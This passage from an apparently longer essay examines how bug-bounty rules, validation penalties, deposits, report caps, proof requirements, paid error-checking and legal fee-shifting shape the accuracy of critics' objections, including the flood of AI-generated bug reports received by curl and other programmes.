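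- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong. It recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

That last finding shows that a false objection can cause harm as well as waste time, because a reviewer who trusted the objection would have made curl less secure.

Across curl's history, reporters have become much better at finding real defects, but not much better at finding important ones:

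| | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2026, before the scanner's batch | about 15% | about 43% | about 42% |
| Scanner's batch, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The middle row is approximate because it combines the April figure for vulnerabilities with an average for ordinary bugs over a longer part of the year. Even so, the share of reports that described a real defect rose from about 35% to 58%, and reached 91% in the scanner's batch. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity flaws, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

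Whether those 36 findings were noise depends on the decision being made. The maintainers fixed many of the problems, so the findings were useful as comments on the code, but they were trivial as security warnings because no user had ever run into those problems. The 41 correct findings still kept the team busy, and eleven of the bugs remained unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later batches were just as minor.

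Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December reports a second batch of 25 findings, all rated low. The team had a curl release due the following Wednesday, so it postponed all 25 until afterwards. In September, the team had moved a release forward by two weeks because of a single report from the same scanner.

The two cases differ in how the flaws were reported as well as in severity. In September, a person at Anthropic reported one flaw with a working demonstration, while the November list came by automated email. Anthropic may have discarded many weaker candidates before the September report, or the scanner may have found the worst flaw first.

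Some people have stopped claiming that every bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November describes a growing number of AI-assisted bug reports that don't mention security. Volunteers often take these on and submit fixes. In the same week, curl received eight new vulnerability reports and confirmed none.

### Did ending the payments help?

Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the problem. Reporters could earn up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. He called that prospect a pipe dream and the reason "every report is labeled critical". The timing seems to fit his suspicion, since the payments ended in January and the invented reports had practically disappeared by spring.

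But the first signs after the change were contradictory. On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Later that month, he wrote that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", though he wondered whether the move to GitHub had put people off. After curl returned to HackerOne, reports came in faster than ever, even without a bounty.

When a reader asked why quality had improved so suddenly in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That can't be the whole explanation, because curl had dropped its bounty a month earlier and switched platforms twice. But in an informal poll Stenberg ran in April, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Ruby and the Linux kernel, reported similar trends. Ruby had been paying bounties the year before and the Linux kernel's security list offered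 none, so the improvement they shared probably came from better AI.

Paying bounties was neither enough to produce a flood of false reports in 2025 nor necessary for one. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. At Stenberg's talk in February 2026, an audience member described a project that had never paid a bounty but had seen a 600% increase in false reports.

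Even without a bounty, a CVE in a widely used program is good for a researcher's reputation, and an AI company can use one to advertise its tools. So ending the bounty reduces the reward b in the break-even formula, but not to zero. If a report costs a few cents to produce, even a small chance of recognition can make it worth sending.

Yet the operators of several programmes that did pay were still complaining of false reports long after curl's problem with them had cleared up. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, which covers software such as the Go programming language. Google attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The programme's rewards ranged from $100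 to $31,337 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google still takes reports about its software supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the code, and has promised an update in early 2027.

Google had been struggling with AI-written bug reports for months. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that in March Google complained of reports that contained hallucinated details or described bugs with little effect on security, and began to demand better proof. The new requirement evidently didn't solve the problem.

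Other paid programmes had similar trouble:

- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, had offered up to $10,000 for a flaw. Nextcloud's policy of 22 April 2026 says that it suspended payments because of the number of "AI-generated illegitimate reports". Stenberg announced the end of curl's slop problem on the same day.
- Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, saw submissions more than quadruple during three weeks in March. Most were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* (2026).
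- Apple limited open reports in August after unvalidated AI findings filled its review queue, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.

One plausible explanation is that better AI makes accurate reports easy to produce but doesn't make people check them before sending. People who want recognition may avoid sending nonsense under their own names, but someone hoping for $31,337 can send hundreds of unchecked findings and needs only one to succeed. On this view, better tools improved curl's reports, and the lack of a bounty helped keep away people who would have used the tools carelessly.

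The contrast between curl and Google is weak evidence for this, because they counted different things. Google's rules cover flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of users' data, so a report of a real bug can fall outside them. About 85% of curl's reports in the spring of 2026 were not vulnerabilities either. Stenberg could have used a similar standard to call the vast majority of them invalid in the same month that he praised their quality. Google has not said how many of its rejected reports described made-up bugs and how many described real but minor ones.

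The programmes also differ in ways besides pay. curl is a single program that people have examined for almost 30 years, while Google's programme covers many projects of varying age and importance. News coverage also overrepresents closures, because companies announce when they close a bounty but usually not when they can still manage the reports. Paid programmes' experiences vary too. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that the company had recently seen more high-quality submissions made with AI, according to Computing.

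The evidence that better AI improved curl's reports is fairly strong, because reports improved at so many projects at once. The evidence that ending the bounty helped is much weaker, since it rests mainly on a lull in February, when curl had also changed platforms, and on comparisons with programmes that count invalid reports differently.

### Lower prices at the Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's reporters, stopped taking new submissions in 2026. It had awarded over $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for repairing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts* (2026) reported that HackerOne, which runs the fund, said AI-assisted research had upset the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. Node.js relied on the fund and had to stop paying bounties too. Its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due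 to Loss of Funding* (2026) asked researchers to keep reporting without pay.

In May, the fund also cut its rates for reports still awaiting payment. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, gives the old and new amounts. The break-even formula shows what the new rates would mean if the fund reopened with them:

| Severity | Old reward | New reward | New break-even confidence, $100 write-up | New break-even confidence, $1 write-up |
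|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 | 4% | 0.04% |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 | 34% | 0.3% |
| Low | $597 | $68 | never pays | 1.5% |

Someone who spends $100 worth of time on a careful report could no longer make money from a low-severity flaw, even if certain of it. Someone who spends $1 on a report would still profit on average with a 2% chance of success. Cutting the reward would therefore drive away careful researchers before it deterred people who send unchecked AI output. HackerOne did not say the cuts were meant to reduce noise. A spokesperson said rewards adjust automatically to what sponsors contribute, and did not directly answer a question about AI.

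The cuts also reduced the payment for at least one earlier report. A researcher who reported a medium-severity flaw when the rate was $1,843 received $297 months later. Jakub Ciolek, who was still waiting for payment on two flaws, told Lyons that serious researchers would treat such changes as a risk or stop taking part. He has stopped actively hunting for bounties and now reports only serious problems he comes across.

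Ciolek also thinks bounties reward the wrong part of the work. They were designed when the skill of finding flaws was scarce, and AI has made finding them much easier. People still have to confirm that a flaw matters, spot duplicates and release a safe repair. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many researchers were using AI to find the same bugs. Ciolek wants future programmes to pay people for confirming that a flaw matters and helping to fix it, as well as for finding it.

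## Which rules make a critic check before objecting?

Ciolek complains that bounties reward finding flaws rather than confirming them. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) gives a mathematical model of a similar problem, in which a hacker divides time between searching for flaws and checking whether the ones found so far are real.

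The hacker spends t hours searching and turns up D(t) suspected flaws, of which a share φ are real. The hacker then spends v hours checking, which settles I(v) of the suspicions one way or the other. Extra hours bring less and less in both cases, because the easy finds and the easy checks come first. The hacker drops any suspicion that turns out to be false and reports everything else, including whatever is still unchecked. If b is the bounty and W is the value of an hour of the hacker's time, the hacker gains

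U<sub>H</sub> = bφD(t) − W(t + v)

The organisation gains V from each real flaw and spends C on processing each report, real or not:

U<sub>O</sub> = (V − b)φD(t) − C[φD(t) + (1 − φ)(D(t) − I(v))]

The term (1 − φ)(D(t) − I(v)) is the number of false reports, and checking reduces it. But in the hacker's formula v only lowers the payoff, so the hacker does best by not checking. Suppose a critic has ten suspicions about the hospital's plan and two are right. Sending all ten earns two bounties, the same as checking them all and sending only the two, which takes longer. A larger bounty makes the critic search longer and send more reports, both real and false, but it never makes checking worthwhile.

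The result assumes that reports take no effort to send. If they did take effort, checking first would save the critic from writing some of them. The assumption was a simplification in 2016, but AI has since made it nearly true.

### Thresholds, limits and deductions

Laszka and his co-authors compared three remedies. Under an accuracy threshold, the organisation accepts reports only from hackers whose precision stays above a set level. Hackers then check just enough to reach that level. If one in five of a hacker's suspicions is right, the hacker must check 75% of them to reach a precision of 50%, and 91% to reach 74%. Checking adds work to each find, so hackers also search less.

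A report-rate limit caps the number of reports a hacker can send in a given period. A hacker with more suspicions than the cap allows will check some of them to avoid wasting reports on false ones, but a hacker with fewer has no reason to check any. If the cap is very low, hackers stop searching once they have found enough real flaws to reach it.

The third remedy was the researchers' own. They called it a validation reward, but the version they analysed pays a higher bounty and deducts a sum k for each invalid report:

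U<sub>H</sub> = bφD(t) − W(t + v) − k(1 − φ)(D(t) − I(v))

The hacker now saves money by checking, and keeps checking until another hour would reduce deductions by less than the hour is worth.

To compare the remedies, the researchers made up an example in which a real flaw is worth 10 to the organisation, processing a report costs 1, and one suspicion in five is right. With no rule against invalid reports, the organisation's best bounty is 2.07, and 80% of the reports it receives are false. The table shows the largest improvement over that result they found for each remedy, first when all hackers check quickly and then when a second group is much slower.

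| | All hackers check quickly | Some check slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Report-rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best with a mixed group because each hacker can respond differently. According to the paper's equations, quick checkers start checking once the deduction exceeds about 3% of the bounty and check everything once it reaches about 8%, while slow checkers don't start until it reaches 24%. At 10%, therefore, quick checkers check everything, while slow checkers pay the deduction instead of checking. A threshold forces the slow checkers to check too, and many of them respond by searching much less.

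The rate limit is the hardest of the three to set. The best cap in the example is about 0.2 reports per hacker per period. Halving it would leave the organisation about 17% worse off than with no rule, because hackers would stop looking too soon.

With quick checkers, even the well-chosen accuracy threshold removes about a quarter of the real reports along with 93% of the false ones. The organisation in the example still benefits because a real flaw is worth only ten times as much as the work of reading a report. If the hospital's officer spends $50 of time on an objection and a real flaw would do $10,000 of harm, the ratio is 200 to 1. The hospital would then lose more from the flaws it missed than it saved on reading, unless it raised the bounty to restore the lost searching.

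Laszka and colleagues report that other reasonable numbers gave qualitatively similar results, and that none of the remedies helps if the bounty is too low. But the model is purely theoretical and assumes that the organisation recognises every real flaw, which reviewers of plans often can't do.

### How large should a deposit be?

A deduction for invalid reports works like a deposit that the critic gets back only if the reviewer accepts the objection. Let d be the deposit. The critic gains b with probability p, loses d with probability 1 − p, and spends c on the write-up either way, so objecting pays whenever

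p > (c + d)/(b + d)

With no deposit, this reduces to the earlier rule, c/b. To set the break-even confidence at q, the hospital needs a deposit of (qb − c)/(1 − q). For a $500 bounty, a $1 write-up and a target of 20%, the deposit is about $124. The table shows the break-even confidence at several deposits, with a column for critical flaws that earn $5,000.

| Deposit | $500 bounty, $1 write-up | $500 bounty, $100 write-up | $5,000 bounty, $1 write-up |
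|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 20% | 0.02% |
| $25 | 5% | 24% | 0.5% |
| $50 | 9.3% | 27% | 1% |
| $124 | 20% | 36% | 2.4% |

Unlike a cut in the bounty, a deposit leaves the full $500 to pay for the search. It also costs good critics less than a flat fee for every objection, like the one Takáts suggests for banks. A $99 fee would set the same 20% threshold, but a critic who is right 80% of the time would earn about $300 per objection under the fee and about $374 under the deposit.

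The hospital may not want a threshold as high as 20%. On the earlier figures, an objection is worth making at about 5% confidence if the flaw would do $1,000 of harm, and at about 0.5% if it would do $10,000. If the bounties for those flaws are $500 and $5,000, a $25 deposit sets the critic's thresholds at almost exactly those levels. A $124 deposit would deter many low-confidence objections that the hospital would want to hear.

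However, a small deposit gives critics less reason to check. If a write-up costs $1, the critic in the earlier example, who is 40% sure of a flaw, skips the free one-day test when the chance of a rival reporting first exceeds 0.3%. A $25 deposit raises that threshold to about 8%, and a $124 deposit raises it to 37.5%, the same as when write-ups cost $100. The hospital could avoid this trade-off by assigning each part of the plan to a single critic, so that nobody has to race.

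Deposits also punish critics for a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a critic is 95% sure that the order menu is broken but expects the officer to dismiss the problem as a configuration detail six times out of seven. The objection then has about a 14% chance of acceptance, so a $124 deposit would keep the critic quiet.

Cantina, a platform where companies pay researchers for finding flaws in cryptocurrency software, lets each company decide whether to ask for a deposit. Its rules are less strict than the formula. *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives $100 as an example. Researchers get the money back after an ordinary rejection, but lose it for clearly low-effort or AI-generated reports, for repeated abuse, and for deliberately calling a minor finding critical. Cantina's more recent rules still list exaggerated severity among the things deposits should discourage, but their example of a forfeited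 deposit mentions only low-effort and AI-generated findings.

If the platform keeps the deposit after only a fraction s of rejections, the critic should use sd in place of d. If Cantina kept a $100 deposit after every rejection, the break-even confidence for a $500 bounty and a write-up costing $1 would be about 17%. If it kept one in ten, the figure would be about 2%. The lower figure may be sensible, since it spares honest people who turn out to be wrong. But a report can look careful even if nobody checked it. The false reports that took up the most of Stenberg's time were neatly written, and one included invented debugger output, so a rule against visible carelessness might have missed them.

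### Track records and caps

Most platforms restrict who can report and how often, instead of charging money. HackerOne scores the quality of each hacker's past reports and lets companies refuse reports from people whose score, called Signal, is too low. It also introduced a limit on how many reports a hacker can send in a given period. HackerOne's own figures from 2015 and 2016, which Laszka and colleagues cite, put invalid submissions at 54% before it began working on the problem and around 25% after these measures.

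Such a fall would mean 72% fewer invalid reports if the number of valid ones had stayed the same. HackerOne's percentages don't show whether it did, and the model predicts a drop. HackerOne also introduced the two measures at about the same time, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. For comparison, 34.5% of submissions to the public programmes of its competitor Bugcrowd were invalid between January 2013 and June 2015.

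Node.js, whose bounty later lost its funding, adopted a Signal threshold in early 2026 after receiving over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* requires hackers to have a score of at least 1.0. Those who fall short can still contact the security team on Slack, and newcomers with no score can send a limited number of reports.

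The exception for newcomers is hard to avoid, because a hacker can't build a track record without sending a first report. But people can exploit it by opening new accounts, as people banned by curl did. Immunefi, another cryptocurrency platform, has faced the same problem. It lets newly registered researchers send one report every 24 hours until one earns a payment, and it bans every account of anyone who opens several to get around its limits. Code4rena adjusts its caps to each researcher's record. Since 2023, Sherlock has withheld payouts from people with too few valid reports or too low a share of valid ones.

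If a cap allows a critic only five objections to the hospital's plan, raising a weak one means leaving out another, even when objections take no effort to write. A critic with more than five suspicions therefore has a reason to rank them and check the doubtful ones. But if the plan has eight real flaws, the hospital won't hear about three of them.

### Proof before payment

Another approach is to require critics to check their own claims and show the result. In May 2026, GitHub announced that its bounty programme would judge reports more strictly and expect a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. Hackers may use AI as much as they like, but they must confirm its output before submitting it. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced a similar shift for Firefox, from theoretical concerns to confirmed vulnerabilities.

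A deposit makes a false report risky, whereas this rule makes one almost impossible to complete without faking evidence, because the critic must demonstrate the defect. A reviewer can catch a fake by rerunning the demonstration. The critic pays for the test only once and reports only if it succeeds. As AI gets better at building demonstrations, the rule becomes cheaper for honest critics to follow.

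However, it does nothing about trivial objections. Most of the findings in curl's November batch from Anthropic's scanner were real defects, but nearly all were minor. To deal with trivial reports, GitHub now gives branded merchandise instead of cash for a report that leads to a fix in the code or documentation but has no significant effect on security. In July GitHub (2026) also replaced its ranges of payments with fixed sums: $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. This leaves less to argue about within each level, but a hacker who gets a low-severity flaw reclassified as medium gains $1,750, so the temptation to exaggerate remains.

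GitHub also publishes a list of findings it won't pay for. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, by Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, examined the rules of 111 HackerOne programmes in January 2016 and found that many excluded certain low-risk flaws and banned or limited automated scanning. Programmes with longer descriptions tended to fix more bugs, though the extra detail may not be the reason.

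A demand for proof can also exclude real flaws. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), when the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, the people sorting the reports wanted evidence that the keys could be exploited. GitGuardian could have supplied it only by carrying out a real attack, and the reports were closed as "informative", a label that earns no bounty. If the hospital accepted only objections with a demonstration, it would hear about the broken order menu but not about the risk that tired nurses will go back to paper.

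### Letting software do the sorting

HackerOne has combined several of these rules with automatic triage. Lee (2026), the company's head of operations, says in the update *Navigating the AI Wave* that AI-driven reports began arriving in February. The number of reports reached a record high in the third quarter, up 130% on a year earlier and 22% on the second quarter. Between July and September, HackerOne began requiring proof of identity from anyone reporting to a bounty programme, which should make it harder for people to return under a new name.

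In the same months, HackerOne expanded its use of AI agents that close reports without a human analyst. They handle clear-cut spam, duplicates, reports that need no action and reports that don't apply, and they now process close to half of all reports. According to Lee, they match or beat human analysts' accuracy on these easier decisions. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it again, and the company that received the report can reopen it. In October, HackerOne triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year before, and it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

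Lee also says that the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving. But the update doesn't give the share of reports that are valid, so readers can't compare it with the 54% and 25% of a decade ago. Faster triage helps everyone who is waiting, but it doesn't mean that hackers are checking more before they send reports. They may even check less if they know that software will sort the reports.

### When entry rules keep out the wrong people

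Oyama and colleagues argue that deposits, caps and demands for proof can leave a company worse off, because they burden honest researchers but not attackers. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the company's software without reporting it.

Their model extends one by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Researchers join as long as their expected gain covers the cost of taking part, which includes the burden of the platform's rules. Stricter rules raise that cost, so some researchers leave until the gain for those who remain is high enough to cover it. Leaving aside minor flaws, the company's expected cost is

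K(mP<sub>a</sub>L + nP<sub>r</sub>b) + βne

K is the chance that a severe flaw remains when the company releases the software. Each of m attackers has a chance P<sub>a</sub> of finding the flaw first and doing damage L, and each of n researchers has a chance P<sub>r</sub> of finding it first and earning the bounty b. The last term is the cost of triage, which grows with the researchers' total effort. Each researcher puts in effort e, and each unit of effort creates β units of triage work.

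When researchers leave, the company pays fewer bounties and reads fewer reports, but attackers win more of the races. In the main example there are ten attackers, an exploited flaw costs the company 30, and stricter rules cut the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. Whether the company gains depends on β:

| Triage burden β | Company's cost before | Company's cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 |
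| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |
| 0.6 | 18.65 | 16.48 |

The rules become worthwhile at a β of about 0.21. That figure doesn't correspond to a dollar amount, but the threshold was positive in all fourteen sets of numbers tested. The threshold is higher when an exploited flaw causes a larger loss. If the loss is 100 instead of 30, the rules aren't worthwhile until β reaches 0.85. At that point, reading reports costs so much that the company would do better with no programme.

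Those results assume that the company keeps its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that adjusts its bounty never gains from stricter rules, because it can already get fewer reports by paying less. With β at 0.2, it responds to the stricter rules by raising its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67, but the number of researchers still falls from 15 to 6, and its costs rise from 14.56 to 14.99.

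The damage may be hard for a platform to see. In the main example, the researchers who stay face less competition, so each one's chance of success rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. A platform that tracks earnings per active researcher would conclude that its rules were working.

The model contains no low-quality reports, a serious gap that its authors acknowledge. Entry rules exist mainly to keep those reports out, so the model includes the rules' main drawback but omits their main benefit. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. The paper cites data from RAND, a research organisation, in which two parties independently found the same flaw less than 1% of the time within 90 days, and about 40% of the time over 14 years. If researchers and attackers rarely find the same flaws, losing researchers helps attackers less than the model suggests.

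Still, skilled people are probably sensitive to such burdens. Oyama and colleagues note that months before curl dropped its bounty, Stenberg acknowledged that just reducing the reward would make it less attractive to some highly skilled professionals. Laszka and colleagues mention an early proposal to make testers pay to have their reports processed, and they think nobody had adopted it because it would keep many hackers away. Cantina's refundable deposits are a milder version of that idea.

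The paper also offers a test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if its savings in triage and bounties exceed the drop in valid reports of severe flaws multiplied by the harm from one such flaw. Suppose a deposit spares the hospital's officer from reading 100 objections, which saves $5,000. The deposit has helped if the number of real flaws reported stays the same. If it deters a critic from reporting even one flaw that would do $10,000 of harm, the hospital may well have lost money. An error in the allergy lists can hurt patients even when no attacker is involved.

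Automatic triage strengthens the case against entry rules. If software can close half of all reports accurately and cheaply, β falls, and a company has less to gain by turning researchers away. But the software has to be accurate because, as Oyama and colleagues point out, wrongful rejections make taking part less worthwhile and so drive away honest researchers too.

### Paying for the search as well as the find

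In the examples so far, critics had to recover the cost of searching from the bounty. A reviewer can instead pay for the search directly and add a bonus for what the critic finds. The ERROR project has tried this on scientific papers since February 2024. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, the university is funding the project with 250,000 Swiss francs until January 2028. The project chooses influential papers, mostly in psychology, and finds an expert to check each one's data, code and statistics.

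Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. A reviewer who finds nothing still gets at least $285, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The papers' authors also receive 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

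Several features of this arrangement should discourage noise. Each paper goes to a chosen reviewer, who doesn't have to hurry to beat a rival. The project's staff, not the reviewer, decide how severe an error is, and the authors can reply. A careful reviewer who finds nothing is still paid a fixed fee for the work, unlike the auditors who go over budget on a figure that turns out to be correct. But the largest bonus is two and a half times the largest fee, so a reviewer still has a reason to report doubtful errors and describe them as serious.

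The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes the first completed review, in which the psychologist Russell Poldrack checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa. Poldrack looked at a tenth of the studies Wessel had summarised and found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked studies and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the paper's conclusions. Wessel then had trainees recheck all the studies, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones. The journal's editor decided that no correction was necessary.

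Poldrack's objections would count as trivial by the hospital's standard. But ERROR pays for minor errors to learn which kinds occur and how often. Reviewers of plans usually have a narrower aim and could restrict the bonus to flaws that change the decision.

In January 2025, ERROR (2025) announced that a later, more consequential review by Will Lowe had found a major error in a 2018 paper on racial bias and police use of lethal force. The error affected one of the paper's central conclusions, and the project recommended a correction. The authors had volunteered the paper for checking and took the result well.

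The project's co-founder, Malte Elson, wrote in a letter that appears in *The ERROR project* (2025) that it had published four reviews by July 2025, and that only this one found a major error. The project was aiming for about 100 reviews in four years, but at the pace of its first 17 months it would finish about 11. Four reviews are far too few to show whether a fee plus a bonus leads to fewer false objections than a bounty alone, and the project has no comparison group of reviewers paid on other terms.

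Much of the delay came from needing authors' consent. By August 2024, the project had selected 134 papers but had consent to review only 17. A hospital wouldn't have this problem, since it can give an AI system's plan to any critic it likes, but it might also struggle to find reviewers. Nature reports that the people with the right technical skills are often doctoral students or young researchers, who could damage their careers by finding fault with senior colleagues. A junior analyst at the hospital could face the same risk if the chief executive had already praised the plan, and a fee of 1,000 francs might not make up for it.

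## What do legal fees show about paying adversaries?

Lawyers readily find fault with the other side's case because clients pay them to, and each wants the judge to hear only one side. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) defends this practice on economic grounds. When pay can depend only on the final decision, one neutral investigator has little reason to look at both sides of a question, whereas two partisans will each look at one.

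### Why pay a partisan?

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in a simple form that fits the hospital's choice of date. The hospital can keep the planned Saturday, delay the switch or bring it forward. There may be a good reason to delay, such as half-trained nurses, and separately a good reason to hurry, such as an expiring support contract for the old system. The date moves if the officer learns of only one reason and stays if the officer learns of both or neither.

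The officer can't observe how hard an investigator searches or enforce a contract that depends on the quality of the evidence. But everyone can see which date the hospital chose, so the bonus has to depend on that. Suppose that searching one side costs $1,000 and turns up a reason 30% of the time, and that a single investigator earns a bonus if the date moves. Once the investigator has found a reason to delay, searching for reasons to hurry can only lose them the bonus, because a second finding would cancel out the first and the date would stay the same. No bonus of this kind, however large, would make the second search worthwhile.

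The officer could make the investigator commit to both searches in advance, but the bonus would then have to be about $8,300. The investigator would earn $3,500 on average for $2,000 of work. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would be large enough. Paying for an unchanged date is no better, because the investigator can get that result by doing nothing.

Now suppose the officer hires two advocates, one who earns a bonus only if the hospital delays and one who earns it only if the hospital hurries. Let K be the cost of a search and x the chance that it succeeds. An advocate wins by finding a reason when the rival finds none, which happens with probability x(1 − x). The smallest bonus that makes searching worthwhile is therefore

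w = K/[x(1 − x)]

or about $4,760. Each advocate wins 21% of the time, so the two together cost $2,000 on average, exactly what their work is worth.

With AI plans, the criticism usually comes after the proposal. Beniers and colleagues found that this order can save money. If both advocates search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win and will stop, unless the contract also pays for a draw. If the critic starts after the proposer has finished, the officer can base the bonus on what the proposer found. If the proposer finds a reason to hurry, the officer can offer the critic K/x, or about $3,330, for restoring the original date. The drawback is that the decision takes longer, or that the advocates search less if time is short.

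Advocates may also hide what they find, which both versions of the model rule out. An advocate for delay who finds the expiring support contract has an incentive to keep quiet, and the rival has only a 30% chance of finding it. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, modelled this problem with advisers who share the decision-maker's goals but start from different opinions. Advisers who disagree more with the decision-maker search harder but reveal less, and the best choice is still an adviser who disagrees to some extent. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that hears each side's most favourable evidence with an idealised neutral investigator who averages the evidence, and found that neither method was always better.

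The model also leaves out noise. Its advocates can't forge evidence, so an advocate who finds nothing has nothing to present. In a real court, or in AI debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, an advocate with no evidence can still make an argument. So the hospital could pay a critic to oppose the plan, but it would need another rule to penalize weak objections.

### Who pays when a claim fails

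Under the American rule, each side in a lawsuit pays its own lawyer, whoever wins. Under the English rule, the loser also pays the winner's legal costs, up to a reasonable limit. Separately, a lawyer may charge by the hour or work for a contingency fee, which is a share of the award, often a third, if the client wins and nothing if the client loses.

Suppose a claim is worth J, a trial costs each side C, and the plaintiff wins with probability p. Under the American rule, a plaintiff who pays by the hour gains on average from a trial if p exceeds C/J, and a contingency lawyer who takes a share s gains if p exceeds C/(sJ). Under the English rule, a plaintiff who pays by the hour gains on average if p exceeds 2C/(J + 2C). The table shows these thresholds for a trial that costs each side $50,000 and a lawyer who takes a third.

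| Value of claim | American rule, hourly fee | American rule, contingency fee | English rule, hourly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| $300,000 | 17% | 50% | 25% |
| $100,000 | 50% | never pays | 50% |
| $60,000 | 83% | never pays | 63% |

Lawyers paid on contingency are the most selective about cases, because they must cover the whole cost of a case from a third of the award. Lawyers paid by the hour earn the same from a hopeless case as from a strong one, so only the client has a financial reason to drop a hopeless case. The English rule, under which the loser pays the winner's legal costs, discourages weak claims for large sums but encourages strong claims for small ones.

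These thresholds apply to trials, but most claims end before one. An analysis of fee rules by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, focuses on what each side expects from a trial. If the defendant expects to lose $50,000 and the plaintiff expects to gain $40,000, both do better by settling for an amount in between.

A weak claim can therefore be worth money as a threat. Under the American rule, a trial over a $300,000 claim with a 5% chance of success would cost the defendant $65,000 on average, mostly in legal fees, so the defendant might pay a good deal to avoid it. Under the English rule, the defendant's average cost falls to $20,000 and the plaintiff's expected loss rises from $35,000 to $80,000, which makes the threat less believable. A busy officer faces similar pressure, because changing a sound step in the plan may take less time than showing that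 the objection to it is false.

A contingency fee, like a bug bounty, pays only for success. Contingency lawyers are selective because trials are expensive, so the same incentive won't make an AI critic selective if objecting takes almost no effort. If the plaintiff's side could bring the $300,000 claim for $1, the contingency lawyer's threshold would fall from 50% to 0.001%. Under the English rule, the threshold would still be 14%, because a losing plaintiff would owe the defendant's $50,000 in legal fees.

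The English rule also suggests that the deposit on an objection should be about what a bad objection costs the reviewer, which is $50 in the officer's case.

### Florida's experiment with loser pays

Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) uses Florida data to study how the rule changed which claims survived and how they ended. The comparison is useful because the claims under both rules came from the same state and area of law.

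Plaintiffs dropped 54% of their claims under the English rule, compared with 44% under the American rule, and the share that went to trial fell by about half. Plaintiffs who carried on under the English rule won more often at trial, received larger awards and settled for more money, as one would expect if the rule drove out weak claims.

But the average recovery can rise just because plaintiffs drop weak claims. Of every 100 claims, 56 survived under the American rule and 46 under the English rule. If the ten extra dropped claims would have brought in nothing, dropping them would raise the average recovery among the surviving claims by 22%, even if no remaining plaintiff received more. *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule* re-examined the Florida data and calculated limits on how much this selection could explain. The mean and median settlement still increased, which fits the prediction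 that plaintiffs demand more to settle when they can recover their costs by winning.

In the terms used for critics, the Florida results are evidence about precision but not recall. An injured patient with a good case and modest savings might have dropped it for fear of the other side's legal bill, and we can't tell from the payments to other patients how often that happened. Other changes in malpractice law or insurance during those years could also have affected the results.

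Florida's statute exempted insolvent losers from paying the winner's fees, so the rule had the least effect on people with no money to lose. A hospital can avoid this problem by collecting a deposit from critics, although that may exclude those who can't afford one. Unlike a malpractice trial, which ends in a verdict, an argument about whether nurses will go back to paper may never be settled, so the hospital would still need someone to decide who had lost.

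### Punishing baseless filings

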